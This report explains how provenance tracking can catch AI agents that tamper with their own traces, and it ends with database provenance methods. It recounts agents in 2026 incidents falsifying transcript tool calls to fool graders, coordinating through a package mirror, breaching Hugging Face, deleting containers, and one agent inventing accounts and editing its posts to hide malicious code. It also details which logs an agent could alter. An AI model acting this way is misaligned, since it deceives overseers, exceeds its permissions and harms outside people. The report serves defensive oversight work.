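# Provenance tracking for catching AI agents that tamper with their own traces

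## What is an agent's trace, and who can change it?

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. Its trace is all the records meant to show what it did in one run. The main record is the transcript, which holds the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs in order. People supervise agents largely by reading traces, and investigations of failures usually start there because nobody watched the run as it happened.

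An agent with enough access to the machines that hold its trace can delete, alter or invent parts of it. Provenance tracking, which records where data or an action came from and what produced it, is a way to catch this. If a lab has several systems record provenance separately, an agent that falsifies one record will make it inconsistent with the others.

Some parts of a transcript are better evidence than others. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the links in an agent's provenance by origin. The software around the model records some as events happen, such as the link between a command and its output. A person or another model infers others afterwards. The agent declares the rest, for example when it explains why it ran a command, and these are the weakest evidence. An agent that reports "all tests passed" when they failed has made a false statement,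 but it has not tampered with its transcript, which accurately records what it wrote. Tampering means that the record differs from what the agent wrote, what it did or the results it received.

### The harness, the container and the lab around them

The model only produces text. The harness is the software that runs the agent, passes its tool calls to other systems and returns the results. Commands usually run in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* assigns approvals, tracing and the state of the run to the harness, and assigns running commands and changing files to the container. This separation lets audit logs stay outside any one container. Developers can also run the harness inside the container, which is convenient for prototypes, but then the software that records the trace runs in the same isolated environment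 as the commands the model directs.

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, its engineers first put the session log, the harness and the working environment in a single container, and lost the session whenever the container failed. In the later design, the harness calls the container from outside, as it would any other tool, and writes events to a separate append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Anthropic's reasons were reliability, speed and the safety of credentials, not tampering, but the change also moved the log away from where the agent's code runs.

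An agent can also use lab services outside its container. A package mirror is an internal copy of public software libraries, from which containers install what they need. A cluster is a pool of machines on which a scheduler places jobs. Shared storage holds datasets, results and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Credentials are the keys and tokens that an agent's commands present to these services. Most of these services can keep their own logs, often for billing or debugging, and a defender can use those logs to detect tampering even though they weren't designed for it.

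### The path of one tool call

Suppose an agent has finished a job and is about to copy its results file to shared storage. The model generates a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and its arguments, here a shell command. The servers that run the model can keep a copy of every request and reply. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider can check the records that harnesses write. They retrieved a model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched byte for byte what their own logging proxy had captured.

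The harness reads the reply, checks whether the agent may use the tool, and writes the call into the transcript. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) divides the harness into four stores with eight transfers between them, and proposes an audit point on every transfer. Who else can write to the transcript depends on where it is stored. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves transcripts as plain text in the user's home directory, where, according to Anthropic's documentation, "OS file permissions are the only protection". Any program running under that user's account can normally write there, and the agent's own commands often run under the same account. Claude Code can also export a record of each prompt, model request and tool result to an outside collector, but this export is off by default.

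The command then goes to the container. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a setup for customers who supply their own environment, in which a program called an executor runs what the harness requests. In this setup, OpenAI holds the session and the customer owns the machine where the work happens, so each holds a different part of the evidence.

The command starts a process, which has to go through the operating system's kernel to reach the disk or the network. The kernel is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps processes apart. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or send data. The kernel can log these requests whether or not anything about them appears in the transcript. *Airlock* (2026), a design for containing rogue agents, places a recorder of file operations outside the agent's workload. The recorder logs every file creation,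 renaming and deletion, but combines reads and writes into one record per open file to keep the volume down. It sends its records to a remote log so that they survive if an attacker later takes over the machine that made them.

The storage service then checks the credential, stores the file and records the account, file name and time in its access log. A gateway along the route may also log the transfer. The command's output goes back to the harness, which adds it to the transcript and includes it in the next request to the model.

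| Record | Writer | Access an agent would need to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests and replies | Servers that run the model | Administrator rights on those servers |
| Transcript | Harness | Write permission on the file; often none beyond its own if the harness shares its machine and account |
| Logs inside the container | Programs the agent runs | Usually none beyond what it has |
| System calls | Kernel of the host machine | Administrator rights on the host, unless the entries have already left it |
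| Storage and gateway access | The service concerned | Administrator rights on that service |

Each row is an observation channel, a way of recording events with its own sensor, path and storage. The five channels are not always independent. If the harness runs on the same host as the container and the kernel's log is also kept there, an agent with administrator rights on that host could tamper with three of them. Those three then share a trust domain, meaning a set of systems that an agent would control if it gained one particular kind of access.

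In practice, even a second writer is rare. Dai and colleagues had a language model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. It found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, written by the framework's own software, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A model from another vendor reached the same result for fifteen of the frameworks and gave the remaining one partial credit.

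### Four ways a trace can be false

An event may never be recorded in the trace, or someone may delete its entry later. Someone may also alter an entry, so that a failing test appears to have passed, or invent one for an event that never happened. Dai and colleagues count a missing entry as an omission whether the event was never recorded or its entry was later deleted, and the finished record alone may not be enough to tell which happened. The difference matters greatly to a defender because it determines which protection could have worked.

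Tampering after an event has been recorded is the easier problem, because cryptography provides tools for detecting it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same one. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for given data and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone outside the agent's reach holds a fingerprint of the log, they can detect later deletions or changes.

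None of this helps if the entry was false or absent from the start. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, a coding harness. They added a hash chain to its record, so that each entry included a hash of the one before, and then made the harness falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should, because nobody had changed the record after the harness wrote it.

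Designers of secure logs usually acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for tamper-evident audit trails, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event does. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's 1999 logging scheme protects entries written before an attacker takes over the logging machine, but *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that someone still has to specify which events must produce an entry. To guard against tampering before an event is recorded, a lab needs a sensor that the agent cannot switch off or bypass, or a second record of the same event made elsewhere.

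### Integrity, completeness and attribution

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, or if any such change would be detectable. It is complete if every relevant event has an entry. It has attribution if each entry identifies who or what caused the event. A log can have any one of these properties without the other two, though people often use words like "tamper-proof" without distinguishing them.

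*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a teaching case that shows how a log can have integrity and still be incomplete. A firm's agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log of the emails it sends, and the log passes verification. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path the log didn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Because the account is shared, nothing yet identifies the sender. If the agent did send the fourth email, the log is incomplete despite its valid signature.

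The access log on a busy storage server might provide only completeness. It has a line for every write, but it is a text file that several administrators can edit undetected. Every job on the cluster also connects through one service account, so no line identifies the job that made the write.

A log can attribute every action it records but still be incomplete and easy to alter. In a system where agents delegate to each other, for example, each entry might name the person who set the task, the agent that passed it on and the agent that carried it out. But the log might cover only one of the five tools in use and sit in an ordinary database table that anyone on the team can overwrite. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failing, in which a log shows one agent's call to an outside service but omits the other agent that started the work.

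Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish, and Zhao gives a short proof that an agent's own log cannot establish it. Suppose that in one possible history of a month, the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. In another, it also sent a third email without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict, even though the claim "every email had approval" is true only in the first. The only sound verdict is that the log, signed or not, cannot settle the claim.

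A log alone is enough to prove a weaker kind of completeness. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating harm done by groups of agents, numbers the entries in each channel, so a lost entry leaves a gap in the sequence. The numbering shows whether anything that entered the channel has since gone missing, but it can't reveal events that never entered it.

### The checkpoint copy

A lab asks an agent to evaluate a new checkpoint. The agent works in a container, with a credential that lets it read the checkpoint and write its results to shared storage. According to the transcript, it installed two packages from the mirror, loaded the checkpoint, ran the test suite, saved a results file and reported a score. But shared storage now also holds a second copy of the checkpoint, in a directory unrelated to the evaluation. The copy's timestamp in the storage log falls in the middle of the run, yet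 the transcript contains no copy command.

The second copy of the weights is an unexplained effect, a change that appears in an outside record but has no matching entry in the agent's trace. (The reverse is an unsupported entry, whose expected effect appears in no outside record, such as a test run in the transcript for which the cluster has no job.) A lab would want to know about such a copy quickly, since a thief would need the weights, as would an agent trying to run itself somewhere else. The command that made the copy may never have reached the transcript, or someone may have deleted its entry or altered it to look harmless. Evaluation software does not necessarily help determine which of these happened. According to the documentation of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its harness places no constraints on what logs the agent writes, so part of the record of a run can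 be the agent's own account.

The threat model is an agent that starts with the ordinary permissions of its job and may gain more, for instance by using a credential left within its reach or exploiting a flaw in the container. At the start it has no administrator rights on the host, the storage service or the model's servers. Dai and colleagues suspect the harness, whereas this report assumes the harness is trustworthy at first and suspects the agent. That difference disappears once an agent can change the harness's files.

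The assumption is reasonable for AI labs. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates dangerous capabilities, examined the risks from agents already at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face. In a test at Anthropic that METR (2026) describes, a researcher playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. In June 2026, it concluded that doing the same would be very hard for the models of the time.

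Gaps in a trace often have causes other than tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified and found tool calls missing from the records of 19 out of 28 runs. Across all five harnesses they tested, 33 of 365 untouched records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. Retention rules also remove evidence. By default, Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days. When Anthropic still kept everything in one container, its engineers could not distinguish a bug in the harness from a lost network packet or a dead container.

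The fault in SWE-agent could not alone explain the checkpoint copy, because the refused calls never ran and would have left no file in storage. Other innocent causes could explain it. The evaluation script may routinely cache the weights in shared storage, in which case the transcript would show only that the script started. The harness may have crashed after the command ran but before it wrote the entry. A colleague may have used the same credential that afternoon. Or the agent may have misread its instructions and believed the evaluation needed a second copy, which would explain the file but not the missing command.

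## Have agents tampered with their traces, and what gave them away?

In July 2026, agents running inside OpenAI falsified entries in their own transcripts, although every case investigators have found was a small trial of the technique. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue of cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, contains nothing comparable. In June 2026 it listed 44 incidents. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. In five, the agent's concealment could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from a transcript or other log.

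Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own capability tests. In a quick review, its staff picked them as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions they had judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from a language-model agent's search of public documents. Of these, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, and three are from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that took part in METR's February and March 2026 assessment supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

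Each incident has separate grades for overreach and deception, both on a four-tier scale. The tiers depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, and range from an agent that stays within its task to one that resists an active human investigation. Within a tier, Claude Opus 4.7 scored overreach by how hard the same feat would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. For many public cases, the grader had only a short published description.

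The finding that nobody erased a log is limited because the catalogue includes only incidents that someone noticed. An agent that successfully erased the evidence would probably have no entry. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The figures also predate the events at OpenAI, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the total as 44.

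Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes some of the concealment that METR saw in tests. One agent wrote an exploit that would erase itself after running, to get past a file integrity check. Another faked a screenshot of a web application as proof that it had finished. A third accidentally saw the right answer, then widened its confidence interval so that its estimate would not look implausibly precise. All three falsified something they had produced but did not alter the transcript of how they produced it.

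### What the agents at OpenAI altered

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI resumed its evaluations on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data stored inside, as proof. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but the agents found that they could leave messages in the package mirror. By 13 July, METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

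Many of the agents had tasks that no model is known to have solved. OpenAI reports that the benchmark has 198 such tasks out of 898, and that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to compute their flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained by the intended method.

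According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the computed flags. Instead, they spent days trying to falsify transcripts.

OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. They started with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, including the models' raw reasoning, plus a copy of the message board. At least 20% of the agents in these transcripts expressed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted other ways of interfering with the scorer. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls.

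The technique improved quickly. On 9 July, agents could only place false text in front of a command's true output, and at least 30 had done so by the end of that day. By 11 July they could suppress the true output, and then make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, the transcript shows a command to print the word "REAL" and then wait, but the output is a different word, returned without any wait. All the falsified calls that METR found were small, obvious tests like this one. It found no agent that had used the technique to stage a convincing break-in, as the agents hoped to do.

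The transcripts gave the agents away because they recorded the preparations an agent had to make before falsifying anything. In its reasoning, the agent described the plan and often celebrated when it worked. The agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The message board also contained the shared tools and reports from agents that had tried them. An agent that kept its reasoning bland and falsified only plausible outputs would have been much harder to spot, and METR does not rule out having missed some such agents.

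Even the obvious cases were easy to overlook. When language models first searched the transcripts for deception, they missed the falsified calls. METR found them on its third visit, while following up an earlier search, and only then ran a search specifically for transcript tampering. That search also missed some falsified calls, including those of the agent that had founded the main message board.

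Failed attempts may also have left evidence by ending several agents' runs at once. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, the most in any five-minute interval of the surrounding 16 hours. Another agent then warned the board to abandon an experiment that volunteers had been running on themselves. METR did not confirm that the experiment had ended the runs. Still, a lab can notice such a cluster of stopped runs without reading any transcripts.

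### Attempts to erase earlier entries

An agent that had already seen its computed flag could not hide this by falsifying later tool calls, because the evidence was earlier in the transcript. Many of these agents wanted to rewrite or delete that evidence, and they commonly edited the logs they could reach inside their own containers. The edits did not change the transcripts that METR read, because a different mechanism had recorded those. The agents usually suspected this. One deleted its local files anyway, reasoning that a scorer would probably still see the originals but that deletion might help.

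METR found no agent that had succeeded in changing an earlier entry of its real transcript by 13 July, nor any partial success that was nearly as sophisticated as the falsified tool calls. It could not rule out that one had succeeded, partly because container resets, which came in waves, removed recent activity from the transcripts. METR estimates that resets removed the record of 3 to 4% of what the agents did after they found the message board. When it traced a sample of 100 messages back to their authors, two came from activity that a reset had wiped. Some agents tried to trigger resets, partly to clean their transcripts. METR is fairly confident that they failed, given how much effort they put in and how often their attempts failed, but a successful attempt would have erased the evidence that an agent had triggered the reset.

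METR's investigation also stopped at 13 July, before the agents gained more access to OpenAI's systems. By 19 July they had administrator rights on the cluster that ran the package mirror. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, so agents could have edited messages before anyone saved them. METR thinks this is unlikely because it never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message and the agents had little reason to tamper with them.

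### Did the tampering affect OpenAI's logs?

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR. Both reports describe agents trying to erase or alter their outputs and logs, and writing about it openly in their reasoning. Both conclude that the agents were trying to fool automated graders and made little effort to deceive people. Neither describes a successful edit of an entry already in the transcripts.

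OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about whether the tampering altered the actual records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", while METR writes that agents used the falsification technique "to alter outputs in our actual transcripts". Neither report addresses the other's statement. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI's report does not mention the 96 transcripts.

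The statements may concern different logs, with OpenAI's graders and monitors reading something other than the transcripts OpenAI handed over. But METR guessed that if OpenAI had run a model to check how agents got their flags, that model would have read transcripts like the ones METR had. Another reason for doubt is that the false output went back to the agent as the result of its command, so any log of what the model received should contain it. Only a log made closer to where commands run could have left it out.

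OpenAI may instead be using "affected" more narrowly, to mean changed after logging. The agents falsified these calls before they were logged, so if nobody changed the entries afterwards, the log has integrity in the sense used earlier even though these entries are false. This is the most likely reading, and it would make both statements true. But it wouldn't reassure anyone who supervises agents by reading transcripts, because a monitor could still have seen a harmless command where a different one had run. Alternatively, OpenAI's statement may not cover the 96 transcripts, since it is limited to attempts that OpenAI itself observed.

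OpenAI could settle the question by naming the logs that its graders and monitors read, then comparing the entries for the falsified calls with a record made outside the virtual machine that held each agent's container. The record must come from outside that machine because agents had broken out into it too. OpenAI's statement is true in its plain sense if the monitors' log shows the commands that really ran, but if the log shows the false commands, the monitors were given falsified records. It isn't public whether a suitable outside record survives. For 20 tool calls, OpenAI retrieved exact times that were missing from METR's transcripts, so some further record of the calls existed.

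### What raised the alarms at OpenAI

None of the alarms came from a transcript. On 27 June, before the July evaluations began, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep (a systematic test of which services would answer) inside the research network. Responders traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run and found agents using the package mirror as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had obtained administrator rights over the mirror the day before.

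The second alarm was an outage late on 4 July, when agents overloaded the mirror with traffic. A monitoring alert followed on the 5th, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account, unfamiliar plugins and changed settings. OpenAI took the mirror offline, kept its storage as evidence and started a new one. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the messages between agents. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were leaving each other messages again the next day.

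On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, the monitoring tool flagged unusual calls from the package mirror's accounts to the interfaces that manage identities and permissions. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets from a central store two hours and 40 minutes later, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool.

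The timeline also records that at 17:11 that afternoon, somebody deleted containers and storage volumes that agents had created on OpenAI's cluster. The timeline doesn't record who did this, but OpenAI's responders first appear in it at 17:37, when they began stopping the evaluation. This suggests that the agents deleted the containers and volumes themselves. If so, any logs kept only inside those containers were probably lost.

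OpenAI still had not connected its agents with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had cut off the intruder on 13 July and announced the intrusion on the 16th without knowing which model was behind it. On the 17th, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account that the agents had used for storage on a third company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised during that exchange that this was a single incident.

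Hugging Face then said it had found the hostname of OpenAI's package mirror and the same storage account in its own investigation. A shared credential alone could have meant that two intruders had found the same leak, since stolen credentials circulate. The hostname tied the intrusion to OpenAI's network, and the storage account linked the two companies' evidence. The companies had collected this evidence separately, and neither could have made the match alone.

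The transcripts did contain useful evidence. OpenAI's monitoring of model reasoning had focused on internal coding agents rather than research runs like these. OpenAI now says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate with hindsight, but it is believable given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing.

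### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses language models to sort through security data. The compromise became apparent when the software correlated several signals, none of which was decisive on its own.

To work out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face used some of the agents' own logs, which it retrieved while shutting the intrusion down. The logs came from a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up for running code. The agents had taken it over and used it as their base outside OpenAI. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the resulting timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face deciphered most of the encrypted payloads with an open-weight model, which it could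 run on its own machines. It then matched the actions against its platform logs, including those from its public interface and the machines that process datasets. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July, and the last day's work included cleanup.

The most detailed account of the attack depends largely on logs from a machine where the agents had administrator rights. They could have deleted or changed entries there, and 17,600 is only the number that Hugging Face could recover. The reconstruction is credible because much of it could be checked against platform logs that someone else kept. Even those logs were not fully protected from the agents, who gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines. Neither company reports that the agents altered any logs there.

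A third party, the security company HiddenLayer, also held some of the evidence. It had noticed two public repositories that the agents were using to pass files along, and its systems automatically listed everything in them, including past versions. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of the 547 objects listed. They include the agents' tools, command output and stolen files.

The agents tried to mislead Hugging Face in small ways. One submitted a malicious change to a private code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. Another described a malicious settings file as a test of file formats. METR could tell these descriptions were false because it had the reasoning of the agents that wrote them. Hugging Face also says it had to separate real damage from decoy activity, but it gives no examples.

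### The agent that edited its public posts

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The institute had been running a hacking challenge on a simulated network, 122 times with seven models, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

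The worst case was a Mythos 5 agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press for its approval. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent used one of its false accounts to try to discredit Demir. It also denied wrongdoing, then replaced the malicious part with a new variant while publicly claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. According to AISI's summary, the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless.

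In this case the transcripts were better evidence than the public posts, although an outside record is normally more trustworthy than anything the agent can write to. The agent controlled the accounts that the posts belonged to, so it could rewrite the posts. AISI held the transcripts, and it found no attempt by any agent to attack its systems. Its staff established what had happened by searching the transcripts automatically and then having experts read them.

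The network traffic was the only reason to investigate. The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alarm, and AISI acknowledges that general network monitoring caught it, because nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself. The agent had used Tor to get around some network restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, which the test allowed, the alarm might have come later or not at all.

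It is less clear what the agent thought it was doing. In reasoning that iTnews quotes from AISI's technical report, it judged that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI calls the evidence on this point mixed. In another incident, involving Australian government websites, investigators could not tell whether the cover-up was deliberate. Records can show that someone changed a post or deleted a file, but investigators usually need the agent's reasoning, if anyone kept it, to learn why.

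### Altered records in simulations

Agents have also changed records in simulated settings. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found a case where an agent was told to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular "updated" time. The interface had no function for setting that time. The agent explored its environment, obtained administrator rights and changed the time directly. It earned a positive reward, which can reinforce this behaviour.

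Nothing suggests that this agent meant to deceive anyone, since the task itself required a time that the site would not have recorded. But investigators often use timestamps to match one record with another, and an agent that has learned to treat timestamps as obstacles could spoil that comparison without meaning to hide anything.

The researcher's exercise against Anthropic's monitors was a simulation too, and is no evidence that a model would attempt the same.

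| Incident | What the agents concealed | Record that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's capability tests, up to spring 2026 | How they had obtained or checked their results | Transcripts of the tests |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, 9–13 July 2026 | Which commands ran and what they returned | Preparations and reasoning in the same transcripts; the agents' message board |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 9–13 July 2026 | The purpose of code changes and the contents of encrypted payloads | Hugging Face's platform logs; agents' logs from the outside sandbox; OpenAI's transcripts |
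| OpenAI's cluster, 19 July 2026 | Possibly the containers they had created, which somebody deleted | OpenAI's timeline lists the deletion but not the record behind it; an alert about identity calls had started the investigation |
| AISI's hacking challenge, 25–28 July 2026 | The purpose of malicious code and the original form of public posts | Network monitoring raised the alarm; transcripts showed the rest |
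| Mock social media site in OpenAI's training (simulation) | The true time of a post | The model's recorded reasoning |

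## How does database provenance show that something is missing?

In most of these incidents, investigators noticed something odd, such as unusual traffic or an unfamiliar user account, and worked back to its cause. Database researchers have studied a better-defined version of this task since about 2000. Given a query's result and the tables it came from, they work out which rows produced it. Their methods can also explain why an expected result is missing, and they lead to a simple check on agents, which is to confirm that every new file in storage has a source.

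### One query, four kinds of provenance

Suppose a lab keeps a table of evaluation runs and a registry of its checkpoints. The labels on the left are only for reference.

| Label | Table | Row |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | Runs | Run 101, checkpoint Alder, pass |
| r2 | Runs | Run 102, checkpoint Alder, pass |
| r3 | Runs | Run 103, checkpoint Birch, pass |
| r4 | Runs | Run 104, checkpoint Cedar, fail |
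| c1 | Checkpoints | Alder, vision team |
| c2 | Checkpoints | Birch, speech team |
| c3 | Checkpoints | Cedar, robotics team |

A query returns every checkpoint that has passed at least one evaluation, along with its team. The database joins each run to the registry row for the same checkpoint, keeps the runs that passed, and drops every column except checkpoint and team. Alder then appears twice, once for each passing run, so the database merges the duplicates. The result is Alder with the vision team and Birch with the speech team.

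The lineage of a result row is the set of input rows that contributed to it. Alder's lineage is {r1, r2, c1}. Cui, Widom and Wiener defined lineage for data warehouses in 2000, and *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) restates the definition as three conditions on each step of a query. First, running the step on the lineage alone must give exactly that result row. Second, each row in the lineage must be able to contribute, so the step must still produce something if that row is the only one kept from its table. Third, the lineage must be the largest set that meets the first two conditions, so that it omits nothing relevant.

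Lineage doesn't show whether Alder needed both runs. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced why-provenance, which lists sets of rows, called witnesses, that are each enough to produce the result. Alder has two witnesses, {r1, c1} and {r2, c1}, so it needed c1 but only one of the runs.

They also introduced where-provenance, which traces a single value to the cells it was copied from. The word "vision" comes from the team column of c1. The join requires the names in both tables to match, so the where-provenance of "Alder" depends on which table's name column the query copies. Cheney and colleagues use a similar pair of queries to show that where-provenance can differ even when the results are always identical. A defender can use where-provenance to work out who could have changed a value. An agent that can write to Runs but not to the registry could invent a pass for Alder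 but couldn't change the team.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, replaced these sets with algebra and called the result how-provenance. Each input row gets a variable, here its label. Joining two rows multiplies their variables, and merging duplicates adds them. A filter multiplies by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if it doesn't, where 0 means that the row is absent. Alder's provenance is therefore the polynomial

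r1·c1 + r2·c1

and Birch's is r3·c2.

A semiring is a set of values that can be added and multiplied by most of the usual rules of arithmetic, but not necessarily subtracted. Green and colleagues proved that the labels must form a semiring in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter for queries to keep properties that databases rely on, such as giving the same result regardless of the order of joins. Polynomials are the most general case, so an investigator can compute one once, substitute values later, and get the same answer as rerunning the query on those values. For example, setting every variable in Alder's polynomial to 1 gives 2, the number of ways to derive that result.

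### Setting a distrusted row to zero

Suppose the lab learns that the agent behind run 101 could have written r1 itself. The lab sets r1 to 0 and every row it still trusts to 1. Alder stays in the result because of run 102. The same substitution works for any other combination of rows.

| Distrusted rows | Alder: r1·c1 + r2·c1 | Birch: r3·c2 |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0·1 + 1·1 = 1, survives | 1·1 = 1, survives |
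| r1 and r2 | 0·1 + 0·1 = 0, fails | 1·1 = 1, survives |
| c1 | 1·0 + 1·0 = 0, fails | 1·1 = 1, survives |
| r3 | 1·1 + 1·1 = 2, survives | 0·1 = 0, fails |

Green and colleagues wanted the method for ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system where participants decide which data to trust. In one of their examples, two results have the same lineage, rows x and y, but their polynomials are 2x² + xy and 2y² + xy. Deleting row y, by setting y to 0, removes only the second result. The lineage isn't enough to predict this, but the witnesses are. The polynomial also shows how many derivations there are and how often each one uses a row.

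*ProvSQL* (2025), a current system for tracking provenance, can also calculate how probable a result is. If r1 and r2 are each genuine with probability 0.8, independently, and c1 is certain, Alder's result holds with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. But if both rows come from the same trust domain, so that one agent could have written both, they may be genuine or false together. In that case the second row adds nothing, and the probability is only 0.8.

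### Why an expected row is absent

Cedar isn't in the result, so its polynomial is 0. It would also be 0 if nobody had evaluated Cedar or if its registry row had disappeared. Why-not provenance is a way to look for the reason Cedar is missing.

*Why not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009) looks for the step in the query that removed the row. The method starts with input rows that could have led to the missing result, here r4 and c3, and follows them through the query until a step removes them. The filter that keeps only passes removes Cedar. *PUG* (2018) handles why and why-not questions in one framework, since asking why a row is absent is the same as asking why it is present in the negated query.

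Another approach is to find the smallest change to the data that would make the row appear. For Cedar, adding one passing run would be enough. *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs* (Comer and Tannen, 2026) shows that, for a fixed query from a large class, a computer can find this change in polynomial time. If the query is part of the input and may both join tables and drop columns, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Finding the fewest deletions that would remove a result is NP-hard even for some simple fixed queries.

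A defender can treat the smallest repair as the least that an agent would have to forge. An agent could get Cedar into the result by adding one false row to Runs. To remove Alder, it would have to break both witnesses, which takes either two deletions from Runs or one from the registry.

An investigator can apply the same reasoning to a transcript by treating it as the result of a query, with events as the input and the harness's recording rules as the steps. This can identify a loss that didn't come from tampering. When SWE-agent rejects a reply with several tool calls, for example, its own rule accounts for the missing calls. But if someone deletes an entry afterwards, the method won't find the deletion, because it isn't a step in the query. The investigator can conclude only that no recording rule accounts for the gap.

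### Every artifact needs a producer

AI agents mostly work with files and commands, which need a more general model of provenance. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes provenance as a graph with three main kinds of node: entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data or some other thing. In Dublin Core's summary of the standard, an activity occurs over a period of time and acts on entities, and an agent bears responsibility. An agent in PROV can be a person or an organisation as well as an AI agent.

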